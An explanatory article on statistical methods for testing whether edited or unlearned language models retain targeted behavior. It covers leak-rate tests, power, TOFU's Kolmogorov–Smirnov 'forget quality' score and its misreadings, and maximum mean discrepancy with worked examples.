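# Statistical tests for residual behavior in edited and unlearned models

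## The three models and the hypotheses being tested

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), samples one, and repeats. Developers sometimes want to change what a trained model produces on one narrow subject without retraining it from scratch. Model editing replaces a particular association, such as an outdated fact. Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training data, such as one person's private records or a copyrighted book. After either one, an evaluator has to check whether the old behavior is gone. Because the outputs are random, a few clean answers are weak evidence that it is. A model that gives the unwanted answer one time in twenty will pass a ten-question check about 60% of the time. Statistical tests let an evaluator draw conclusions about a model from a limited number of outputs while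 controlling the rate of false alarms.

### The original, the edited and the never-trained model

The original model is the model before the change, and the edited model is the model after it. In an example from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the original model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". The paper's method, ROME, makes a small change to the weights of one middle layer, and the edited model then answers "Paris".

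On their set of deliberately false facts, Meng and colleagues count an edit as successful when the new answer is more probable than the old one. This alone is a weak check on the old answer, since a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris would pass if it gave Paris a probability of 0.5 and Seattle 0.4. The margin in their experiments was much wider, averaging 97.9 percentage points for ROME on GPT-2 XL. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. The model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately, so the old fact can survive in the reverse phrasing. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that an edit supports a claim of removal only to the extent that someone has measured what remains of the old influence.

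Measuring what remains requires a third model, the never-trained reference, which developers train in the same way but without the targeted data. In the standard example, *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned language models on the result. One invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes mostly historical fiction. Since she does not exist, a model can have learned about her only from that data. The task is to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, whose questions make up the forget set. The reference is the same base model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

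Reference models are rarely this easy to produce. For the Space Needle example, this would mean retraining GPT on a corpus with every mention of the tower's location removed. *SALMUBench* (Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez, 2026) did build a matched pair of image-and-text models from scratch. Both were trained on about 400 million ordinary items, and one was also trained on 60,000 sensitive items. The paper reports about 65 hours of training on 128 GPUs.

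The test needs a reference, rather than a requirement that the unwanted answer never appear, because a model that never saw a fact can still guess it. For example, it could easily guess that a novelist's genre is "historical fiction". *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a retrained model may get some of the forget set right through generalization, and that a successfully unlearned model should then get those items right too.

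Suppose that on a set of target prompts, the leak rate, or how often a model gives the targeted answer, is 90% for the original model, 5% for the edited model and 1% for the never-trained reference. The residual behavior is the difference of four percentage points between the edited model and the reference. An edited model with a leak rate of zero would not match the reference either. It might, for instance, refuse every question that contains the name, and Xu and colleagues note that refusal alone does not establish removal.

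The meaning of "never trained" depends on the request. If the aim is to undo training on ten specific documents, the reference model is trained on everything except those ten. It may still leak almost as often as the original, because a thousand other documents could teach the same thing. If the aim is to remove the behavior itself, the reference model's training data must contain no instance of it. Triantafillou and colleagues would call the first aim "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the second.

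### Samples, errors and power

A test uses a sample of outputs. For language models, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) defines one observation as a prompt together with a completion. The evaluator draws the prompt from a fixed distribution, and the model generates the completion at random. Both models must receive prompts from the same distribution and use the same decoding settings. Many benchmarks use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, but Gao and colleagues point out that this compares only the peaks of the two distributions. If the edited model's 5% leak rate comes from a one-in-twenty chance on every prompt, greedy decoding may never show a leak.

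Suppose the evaluator takes one completion on each of 100 target prompts from both the edited model and the reference, and finds 5 leaks from the edited model and 1 from the reference. The null hypothesis, which the test assumes unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it, is that both models leak at the same rate. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If it made no difference which model produced an output, the 6 leaks among the 200 outputs would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 21% of the time, so p is about 0.21 (by Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible splits). This does not mean there is a 21% chance that the models leak at the same rate.

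Evaluators usually reject the null hypothesis when p is at most 0.05. That threshold sets the rate of false positives, cases where the test rejects a true null hypothesis. Here the test does not reject the null hypothesis even though the true rates, 5% and 1%, differ, so the result is a false negative.

Power is the probability of detecting such a difference. With 100 outputs per model, the power to distinguish a 5% leak rate from a 1% rate is only about 19%. About four out of five such evaluations would miss the residual behavior, so a high p-value from a sample this small is weak evidence that the behavior is gone. With 500 outputs per model, power rises above 90%, and a typical result of 25 leaks against 5 gives a p-value of about 0.0003.

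It is good practice to calculate a test's power before running it. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, pools 600 queries and reports a power above 0.95 to detect a 30% relative reduction in its leak measure. The choice of comparison matters as much as the power. *K-Bench* measures the reduction against the model without any intervention, and in the running example a 30% reduction would still leave the model leaking 63% of the time.

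### Comparing with the original, comparing with the reference

The null hypothesis "edited equals original" is easy to reject when an edit has done anything substantial. Ten outputs from each model are enough if nine leak from the original and one leaks from the edited model (p is about 0.001). But incomplete edits also lead to rejection. If an edit cut the leak rate from 90% to 45%, 100 outputs would clearly distinguish the edited model from the original, even though it would still give the targeted answer nearly half the time.

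Rejecting "edited equals original" shows that something changed, but the evaluator still has to find out what, because the targeted behavior may not have changed at all. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on a dataset of computer code and then compared it with the unmodified version on prompts from Wikipedia. After just one pass through the data (42 optimization steps), their test detected a difference more than half the time, so light training on one subject had shifted the model's writing on another.

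Testing "edited equals never-trained" comes closer to what an evaluator wants to know. If the test compares leak rates on target prompts and the edited model's rate is higher, a rejection is good evidence of residual behavior. If it compares whole outputs, a rejection is evidence only that the two models differ. The difference might be a trace of the old answer, but it might equally be a new tendency to refuse or clumsier prose.

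In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) trained an image classifier, applied several simple methods to make it forget ten images, and compared each result with a model retrained without those images. Their most sensitive tests for exact equality rejected equality for every method every time. The tests also rejected equality every time for two models trained without the ten images, one with a different batch size and the other with half as many training steps. These last rejections came from ordinary variation in how people train models.

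*New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) cites recent work showing that the usual unlearning methods, which adjust the finished model without retracing its training, cannot reproduce a retrained model exactly. If so, the strict null hypothesis is false from the start, and a test with a large enough sample will reject it. The size and kind of the difference then matter more than whether the test rejects the hypothesis.

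An evaluator hopes to find that the edited or unlearned model differs clearly from the original and closely matches the reference. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result like this for a model that keeps its knowledge of the Harry Potter books in a component that its developers can switch off. The model predicted the text of the books better than a model retrained without them when the component was on, and matched the retrained model when it was off.

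### Target prompts and unrelated prompts

A test covers only the prompts it includes, so target prompts, which probe removal, should include more than the wording used for the edit. In an example from *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025), an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New York. The evaluator tries the edited sentence, a paraphrase ("Eiffel Tower stands in"), and a neighboring fact that should not change ("The Louvre Museum is located in"). Even paraphrases can overstate an edit's success. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier work, that success on the edited prompt can degrade when people ask natural questions and let the model answer freely.

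Unrelated prompts test for side effects, and the natural comparison is with the original model, since its answers to them weren't supposed to change. Meng and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning of the model GPT-J made the new answer more likely than the old one in 100% of cases, but on prompts about neighboring subjects, the share for which the correct answer remained more likely fell from 83% to 10%. ROME did about as well on the edited facts and kept that share at 79%.

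How closely the test questions relate to the forgotten material also matters. Maini and colleagues test three sets of questions, progressively further from their forget set: the other invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. With one unlearning method, answers about the other invented authors deteriorated sharply, those about real authors less, and those about world facts hardly at all, so a test that used only world facts would have found almost no damage.

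Results on forget and retain queries should be judged separately. *K-Bench* puts the tests for each kind of query in a separate family and corrects each family for the number of tests in it, because removal and preservation are different questions. If the tests were pooled, a large change on unrelated prompts could also be mistaken for evidence about the target.

### Unlearning as indistinguishability

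The comparison with the never-trained reference has a formal counterpart in the usual definition of unlearning, which researchers adapted from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one record in its input. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the full training data, $S$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the data, so $A(D \setminus S)$, the model retrained without the forget set, stands for a whole distribution of possible models. So does the unlearned model $U(A(D), S, D)$. The procedure achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

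$$\Pr[U(A(D),S,D) \in R] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. In words, no property of a model may be much more likely after unlearning than after retraining, or the reverse. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ allows a small absolute excess. With both parameters at zero the distributions must be identical, and the unlearning is exact.

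The guarantee also holds for anything computed from the model, including a single sampled answer. If the 5% and 1% in the running example were averages over many training runs, $e^{\varepsilon}$ would have to be at least 5 when $\delta = 0$, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least 1.61. When $\varepsilon = 0$, $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.04. The evaluator has to decide whether that is close enough, ideally before seeing the data.

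*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), the report on a public competition, uses a theorem that links the definition's two parameters to the error rates of any test for telling an unlearned model from a retrained one. When both parameters are zero, the test's false positive and false negative rates add up to at least one, which is no better than guessing.

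*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) turns this into an audit. The null hypothesis is that $\varepsilon$ is at or below some bound, and it is rejected when an attacker guesses too well which data the model had to forget. The resulting lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ were very small for methods with a mathematical guarantee but often exceeded 50 for methods without one, which is too high for any claim of near-indistinguishability to hold. Such an audit can refute a claim but not confirm it, because a low bound may only mean that the attacker was weak.

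The definition concerns distributions of whole models, so agreement on a finite set of prompts does not satisfy it, as Xu and colleagues stress. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", goes further and rejects the term for interventions that only change outputs. An evaluator who compares two leak rates has checked one consequence of the definition, on one set of prompts.

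### What the evaluator can see

The hypotheses an evaluator can test depend on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. Black-box access lets evaluators send prompts and read the text output. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as token probabilities or some activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output). White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, and allows further training. Outside auditors often have only black-box access, which is all that the tests of Gao and colleagues require.

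Token probabilities greatly reduce the sampling an evaluator needs. With text alone, the evaluator has to count how often "Seattle" appears across hundreds of completions to learn that the edited model still gives that answer 5% of the time. Token probabilities give the figure for a given prompt in one pass, at least for an answer as short as a city's name.

Tests on activations use a different null hypothesis, that the edited model and the reference match internally as well as in their outputs. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) finds that a model can appear from its outputs to have forgotten the forget set while information about that set remains recoverable from its internal representations. Such a model could pass every test on text and still fail a test on activations.

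## Testing one score per question with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The simplest way to compare an edited model with its reference is to reduce each model's behavior on each question to one number, then compare the two lists of numbers with a standard statistical test. The best-known use of this approach in unlearning is TOFU, Maini and colleagues' benchmark of 200 invented authors. Researchers still use its test widely and often misread the result.

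### The truth ratio

TOFU's test measures the probability that the model assigns to each of several ready-made answers, so the evaluator needs access to token probabilities as well as text. For the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, GPT-4 rephrased the correct answer from the training data as "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction". It also wrote five wrong answers on the same pattern, including one that gives her genre as romance. The rephrasing matters because training on a sentence raises the probability of that exact wording, and a model could lose the wording but keep the fact.

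The truth ratio compares the wrong answers with the right one. Let $q$ be the question, $\tilde a$ the rephrased correct answer, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of wrong answers and $|a|$ the number of tokens in an answer $a$. Then

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

The exponents correct for length, since a long answer has a lower probability than a short one just because it has more tokens. Each term is an average probability per token. If that average is 0.6 for the correct answer and 0.3 for the wrong ones, the truth ratio is 0.5. The ratio should be well below 1 for a model that knows the fact and near 1 for a model that doesn't. Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nullify*, plotted the ratios for a Llama 2 model trained on all the authors and found a sharp peak just below 0.6. The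 ratios for the never-trained reference spread around 0.9.

Maini and colleagues considered simpler scores, including the plain probability of the correct answer. They rejected that one because two models that were never trained on data about an author can assign the correct answer different probabilities even if only their random seeds differ.

### The largest gap between two curves

The evaluator computes the truth ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference. For each model, the empirical distribution function $F(x)$ gives the share of questions with a truth ratio of at most $x$. Plotted against $x$, it climbs in steps from 0 to 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

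$$D = \sup_x |F_U(x) - F_R(x)|,$$

where $U$ stands for the unlearned model and $R$ for the reference. If 40% of the unlearned model's ratios are at most 0.7, against 25% of the reference's, the gap at that point is 0.15, and $D$ is at least 0.15.

The null hypothesis is that both lists come from the same distribution. If it is true and the scores are independent, chance produces gaps of a predictable size, whatever the shape of the distribution. With $n$ questions per model, the rejection rule that Maini and colleagues give works out to

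$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}.$$

They preferred this test to a t-test or a Wilcoxon test because those mainly compare the centers of two distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can also detect a difference in spread or shape.

TOFU reports the test's p-value and calls it "forget quality". A value near 1 counts as strong forgetting, and a value below 0.05 means the test detects a difference between the unlearned model and the reference.

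### Results on TOFU, from 2024 to 2026

Maini and colleagues first tried the test on cases where they knew the answer. Two different models, Llama-2-7B and Phi, trained on the same 180 authors and questioned about those authors, gave a p-value of 0.90. When they compared one model's ratios on authors it had studied with its ratios on authors it had not, p was $1.1 \times 10^{-19}$. For the comparison that matters in practice, between the original model and the reference on the 20 authors to be forgotten, p was $2.4 \times 10^{-19}$. (A table in the paper's appendix gives $1.1 \times 10^{-19}$ for this last pair, so the two tiny values may have changed places.)

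They then tested four simple unlearning methods. Gradient ascent, for example, runs training in reverse on the forget set to make the correct answers less probable. With two authors to forget, no method reached a p-value of 0.05, even when they unlearned Phi for twice as long. With more authors, some models reached high p-values, but by then those models were of little use. An unlearned Llama model answered a question about one author's future plans by repeating the word "running".

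Later methods score far higher. In *DP2Unlearning*, Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025) first train a model on text with the revealing phrases randomly replaced, then fine-tune that model on the remaining data for each deletion request. With Llama 2, they report p-values of 0.9999, 0.87 and 0.18 for 2, 10 and 20 forgotten authors. Zhai and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and shift the model's activations while it reads a question. They report 0.96 for 10 authors and 0.58 for 20. In *Temper-Then-Tilt*, Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) use a small classifier to reweight the model's next-token probabilities. Their p-values, averaged over five trials, are 0.91 and 0.67. They prioritized this score when choosing settings for every method they compared.

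### Why the p-value does not measure forgetting

The p-value depends on the size of the gap between the two samples and on the number of questions, which has nothing to do with how much the model forgot. A p-value of 0.96 should therefore not be read as a better grade than 0.58. Three papers describe the p-value incorrectly. Al Mahmud and colleagues call it the probability that the two samples come from the same distribution. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) treats a higher value as a sign of more complete forgetting, and *CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark that adds images, calls forget quality a "distance" from the reference model.

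TOFU's three forget sets contain 40, 200 and 400 questions. If the gap is 0.15 on all three, the formula gives a p-value of 0.00025 for 400 questions and 0.022 for 200. For 40 questions the p-value is about 0.77, calculated exactly because the formula is accurate only for small p-values. The same gap therefore counts as good forgetting on the smallest set and as clear failure on the other two.

The published results show the same effect. The gaps in this table were calculated from the p-values. For 20 authors, the p-values match a calculation on 300 questions rather than the full 400.

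| Model compared with the reference | Authors to forget | Questions | p-value | Gap $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (Maini and colleagues) | 2 | 40 | 0.0005 | 0.45 |
| | 10 | 200 | $4.7 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.41 |
| | 20 | 300 | $1.1 \times 10^{-19}$ | 0.38 |
| Base model that saw none of the authors (Maini and colleagues) | 2 | 40 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| | 10 | 200 | 0.030 | 0.15 |
| | 20 | 300 | 0.0031 | 0.15 |
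| Unlearned model (Al Mahmud and colleagues) | 2 | 40 | 0.9999 | 0.08 |
| | 10 | 200 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| | 20 | 300 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

For the original model, the gap shrinks slightly from the first row to the third, while the p-value falls by more than 15 orders of magnitude. Al Mahmud and colleagues found that their score dropped for 20 authors, although the answers looked just as well forgotten. They suspected that the test was poorly suited to larger forget sets, and noted that three other measures of the difference between the distributions were close to zero, although two of them rose between 10 and 20 authors. Most of the drop can be explained more simply by the larger number of questions. The gap of 0.075 they measured on 40 questions would have given a p-value of about 0.37 on 300.

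A model can get a low p-value without remembering anything about the authors. The base model had never seen any of the 200 authors, so it had nothing to forget, yet it fails at the 0.05 level on the two larger sets. The reference had trained on the other invented authors, and that difference is enough to shift the truth ratios. A model with random weights does even worse. On 40 questions it gets the same p-value as the original model, 0.0005, because $D$ measures the size of a gap but not its direction, so the p-value alone can't distinguish a model that remembers everything from one that knows nothing.

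A ruined model can also pass the test. Maini and colleagues warned that a model reduced to gibberish might assign similar probabilities to right and wrong answers and so resemble the reference. Al Mahmud and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama 2 forget two authors, and got a p-value of 0.77 from a model that scored zero for general usefulness. Maini and colleagues had got the same value, to four decimal places, from two healthy models that had never seen those authors. When Block and colleagues tested methods for forgetting 10 authors, RMU scored 0.53 but left the model useless, while IdkDPO scored 0.54 and kept most of the model's usefulness. TOFU therefore pairs forget quality with a separate score for usefulness, and forget quality should always be quoted with that score.

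The p-value can also be high despite a leak that affects only a few questions. Suppose an unlearned model retains 10 of 200 answers perfectly and has the same truth ratios as the reference on the other 190. Ten questions can move the curve by at most 10/200, so $D$ is at most 0.05 and the p-value is at least 0.96. If the model retains everything about one author in ten, $D$ is at most 0.10 and the p-value is at least 0.27.

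In the running example, if the score is 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, $D$ is the difference between the leak rates of the edited model and the reference, which is 0.04. By the formula, a gap of that size would need about 2,300 questions per model to reach p = 0.05. Fisher's exact test gave p of about 0.0003 with only 500 outputs per model. The comparison is a little unfair to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, because the formula assumes scores that vary continuously and is too cautious for yes-or-no data. Still, when leaks are rare, it is better to count them directly.

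Some papers use the name "forget quality" for other quantities. *Opt-Out* (2024) uses it for the harmonic mean of three scores on the forget set. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a combination of several scores. The never-trained reference gets 0.696 on this measure, the original model 0.687 and gradient ascent 0.774, so a higher value does not mean a closer match to the reference.

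### Shared questions and shared authors

The p-value formula assumes that all the scores are independent. TOFU breaks this assumption in two ways, which push the result in opposite directions.

First, both models are scored on the same questions. Any model will give some wrong answers low probability and others high probability, so the two truth ratios for a question tend to rise and fall together. The formula assumes that the variation between questions is independent in each list, but much of it is shared and cancels out. The gap is then smaller than chance would produce with independent lists, so the p-value is too high and the test misses real differences.

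The published figures show signs of this. If the null hypothesis is true and the scores are independent, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. Maini and colleagues compared three reference models with one another on questions that both models in a pair had studied and on questions that neither had. All six p-values were above 0.76. Block and colleagues report a five-trial average of 0.91, which is also higher than even a perfect method should reach with independent scores.

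Second, each author has 20 questions, so the smallest forget set, with 40 questions, covers only two authors. Unlearning may work well for one and badly for the other. The 40 questions would then contain far less information than 40 independent observations, and the p-value would be too low for a claim about how the method works on authors in general. The sizes of the two problems vary, so an evaluator can't assume that they cancel. A permutation test can handle both if its reshuffling preserves the pairing of questions and the grouping by author.

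### Dependence on the reference answer

The truth ratio covers only answers written in advance. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, tested how much the choice of answer matters. They used gradient ascent to make a Llama 3.1 model forget two TOFU authors and reported forget quality on a logarithmic scale, where 0 is the best score. The unlearned model scored −5.03, up from −20.73 for the original model, but its score fell to −31.05 when they replaced the rephrased correct answers with the original wording from the training data.

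The second figure fits the model's behavior much better. When asked what one author's parents did, the unlearned model still replied, word for word as in the training data, that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The model still failed the test at −5.03, which is far below the usual threshold for rejection, so it was a mistake to treat a less extreme p-value as progress. Cho and colleagues found a similar drop with 20 authors, so the problem is not limited to small forget sets.

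Adding more reference answers would help, but a model can word the same fact in many ways. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a case in which the probability of the answer, its word overlap with the correct text and the truth ratio all dropped sharply after unlearning, but the model had only rephrased its answer, which still contained the private detail.

*Nullify* shows that a model can score well on the test and still reveal forgotten facts more often than the reference model. Besides the p-values of 0.96 and 0.58, Zhai and colleagues measured how often the model's answers contained the forgotten fact. On plain questions, the rate was 97.5% for the original model, 25.3% with their method and 8.5% for the reference. An evaluator who looked only at forget quality would have missed this residual behavior, a gap of about 17 percentage points from the reference. Under six kinds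 of adversarial prompt, their method and the reference had the same average leak rate, 9.5%. For the kind that puts extra text before the question, however, the rate was 22.2% with their method and 8.7% for the reference.

### The case for the test, and a better way to report it

The test still takes little compute. For each question, each model computes the probabilities of six short answers, so 400 questions take 2,400 such calculations per model, with no text to generate or grade. The test also needs only one reference model. A 2023 unlearning competition asked for more than 500 copies of each model so that entrants could compare outputs example by example. Maini and colleagues judged that this would take too much compute for large language models.

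There is good evidence that the underlying score, the truth ratio, carries information about what a model knows. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models with the forget set's facts and 30 without, and checked how well 12 scores separated the two groups. They measured this by the chance that a score indicates more knowledge for a randomly chosen model with the facts than for one without them. The truth ratio did best, at 0.95. Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with a model that handles images and text. The truth ratio alone reached 0.81, while a score based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reached 0.99, the best of 13, so comparison with a reference seems to have helped considerably.

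These experiments compare models that learned the facts with models that never did, which in the running example is the easy contrast between 90% and 1%. They don't show that the test can detect the last 5%. The truth ratio also did poorly when Dorna and colleagues briefly retrained unlearned models on the forgotten material. The score recovered much faster in those models than in the reference, which suggests that the knowledge had remained after unlearning. On a scale where 1 means no faster than the reference, the truth ratio got 0.43, and *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reports 0.23 for a similar check. Chen and colleagues found almost no such weakness in the truth ratio (0.99) and more in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov score (0.73), so this result may depend on the model and the data.

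Outside a benchmark, a developer who needs to unlearn something usually does not have even one reference model. Dorna and colleagues therefore did not tune unlearning methods on scores that require one. Block and colleagues did tune on forget quality, which requires a reference model, so their results show what the methods can achieve when tuned using a model that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary.

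Where a reference exists, the evaluator should report $D$ itself, the number of questions and an interval for the true gap. A simple interval comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a curve based on $n$ independent scores is likely to stray from the true one. Allowing for error in both curves, it gives a 95% interval of

$$D \pm \sqrt{8.76/n},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. For an observed gap of 0.15, the interval runs from 0 to 0.62 with 40 questions, from 0 to 0.36 with 200, and from just above 0 to 0.30 with 400. These intervals are wide because the inequality holds for every possible distribution, and they can include zero even when p is below 0.05. They also inherit the assumption of independent scores.

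Al Mahmud and colleagues report a p-value of 0.9999 from 40 questions and one of 0.18 from 300 questions. Despite its lower p-value, the second result is stronger evidence that the unlearned model is close to the reference, because the interval for the gap extends only to 0.26, compared with 0.54 for the first. To determine whether 0.26 is close enough, an equivalence test compares the upper end of such an interval with a limit fixed in advance. With a single reference model, some of the gap may also come from ordinary variation between training runs.

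## Comparing whole outputs with maximum mean discrepancy

TOFU's Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses one number per question, computed from prewritten answers. An evaluator often can't predict how an old behavior will be worded if it comes back, and may have only the text the models generate. Texts have no natural order, so there are no curves to compare, but an evaluator can still score how similar any two texts are. If two models produce the same distribution of outputs, two outputs from different models will be as similar, on average, as two outputs from the same model. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far two models are from meeting this condition.

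### Kernels and the MMD formula

A kernel $k(x, y)$ is a function that measures how similar two outputs are. Its value must equal what you would get by describing each output with a list of features (possibly an infinite one), multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and adding up the products. Suppose the only features are whether an output mentions Seattle and whether it mentions Paris, each recorded as 1 or 0. Two outputs that mention only Seattle score 1, and an output that mentions only Seattle scores 0 against one that mentions only Paris.

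Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define the MMD as a maximum, which explains the name. Take a function that assigns a number to every output, average it over each model's outputs, and subtract. The MMD is the largest difference that any function in a chosen family can produce. The family has to be limited. Otherwise it would include a function that equals 1 on the edited model's sampled outputs and 0 everywhere else, and almost any two samples would look completely different. The kernel sets the limit, because it restricts the family to weighted sums of its features and caps the size of the weights. The maximum then has a simple formula:

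$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)].$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are drawn independently from the edited model's output distribution $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are drawn independently from the reference's output distribution $Q$. The first two terms are the average similarities within each model's outputs, and the last is twice the average similarity between the two models' outputs. The result equals the squared distance between the two average feature lists, so a test based on MMD can detect only differences that change the average of some feature.

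With $m$ outputs from the edited model and $n$ from the reference, the usual estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

The first two sums leave out each output's comparison with itself, because including it would push the estimate up. This makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many samples. It can fall slightly below zero when the models are alike, although the true value can't. To get a p-value, the evaluator usually shuffles the model labels among the outputs many times and recomputes the estimate after each shuffle.

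The two samples can differ in size, which helps when one model takes less compute to run. But when Gao and colleagues kept 250 outputs from one model and increased the other's from 250 to 10,000, the power of their MMD test rose only slightly. For samples of equal size, *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) describes a simpler estimate that also drops the terms $k(x_i, y_i)$. It is still unbiased, but it varies slightly more and depends on the order of the outputs.

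If the two distributions are equal, the MMD is zero for any kernel. A kernel is called characteristic if an MMD of zero also implies that the distributions are equal. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) lists the Gaussian kernel, whose value falls smoothly as the distance between two vectors grows, as characteristic, and gives the linear kernel as an example of one that is not. A linear kernel multiplies the raw numbers, so its MMD compares only their means. If one model scores 0.5 on every answer and another scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half, the linear MMD is zero. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two similarly cannot separate distributions that share a mean and variance but have different tails.

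A characteristic kernel guarantees only that a difference will show up given enough data. With a few hundred outputs, a kernel without the guarantee can work much better.

### The running example by hand

Sort every output into two categories, "gives the targeted answer" and "anything else", and let the kernel return 1 if two outputs fall in the same category and 0 if they don't. Two outputs of the edited model match if both leak or neither does, which has probability $0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905$. For two outputs of the reference, the probability is $0.01^2 + 0.99^2 = 0.9802$. An output of the edited model matches one of the reference with probability $0.05 \times 0.01 + 0.95 \times 0.99 = 0.941$. Therefore

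$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 0.905 + 0.9802 - 2 \times 0.941 = 0.0032.$$

There is a shortcut for this kernel, which works for any number of categories. If $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the two models' probabilities for category $c$, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \sum_c (p_c - q_c)^2,$$

which here is $0.04^2 + 0.04^2 = 0.0032$. For the original model against the edited one, it is $0.85^2 + 0.85^2 = 1.445$. That is about 450 times as large, although the gap in leak rates is only 21 times as large, because MMD² squares the gaps. Papers differ on whether they report the MMD or its square. Gao and colleagues use the name "MMD" for the squared quantity.

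If 5 of 100 outputs from the edited model leak and 1 of 100 from the reference model does, the unbiased estimate is 0.0020. If 3 of 100 leak from each model, the estimate is −0.0012.

The choice of categories determines what a rejection means. Suppose refusals get their own category, and the probabilities of leaks, refusals and other answers are 5%, 60% and 35% for the edited model and 1%, 0% and 99% for the reference. MMD² rises to 0.77, of which the leaks contribute 0.2%. A test would easily reject equality, even if the leak rates matched exactly. If the evaluator instead uses a kernel whose only feature is whether the output leaks, MMD² is $0.04^2 = 0.0016$, and the test compares only the two leak rates.

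After a rejection, an evaluator can use the witness function derived by Gretton and colleagues to find out which outputs caused it. For any output, the function is proportional to the output's average similarity to the edited model's outputs minus its average similarity to the reference model's outputs. In the example with refusals, this difference is 0.60 for a refusal, 0.04 for a leak and −0.64 for any other answer. An evaluator who ranked the sampled outputs by this difference and read the top ones would see that refusals separate the two models far more than leaks do.

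### Kernels for text

The similarity of two texts partly depends on the prompts that produced them, so it makes sense to compare outputs only when they come from the same prompt. Gao and colleagues do this by setting the kernel to zero whenever the prompts differ. The test then also reflects how leaks are distributed over prompts. The edited model, with its 5% leak rate, could leak 5% of the time on every prompt, or every time on one prompt in twenty and never on the others. Against a reference that leaks 1% of the time on every prompt, the average MMD² per prompt is 0.0032 in the first case and 0.098 in the second.

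The simplest kernel for text returns 1 if two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. It is characteristic and suits short answers, but even a single model rarely produces the same long answer twice. Gao and colleagues used it on 50-token continuations of Wikipedia passages to test whether a model's weights had been rounded to 4 bits each. The test detected the change 5% of the time, no more than its allowed false positive rate. It detected the change 77% of the time when the prompts were programming exercises, which leave less freedom in how to answer.

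The all-substrings kernel counts every sequence of tokens that two texts share, so a leaked phrase counts as a match even if it appears in a different place in each text. This kernel is also characteristic, but it is so slow that Gao and colleagues ran only 20 simulations with it, compared with 100 for the others.

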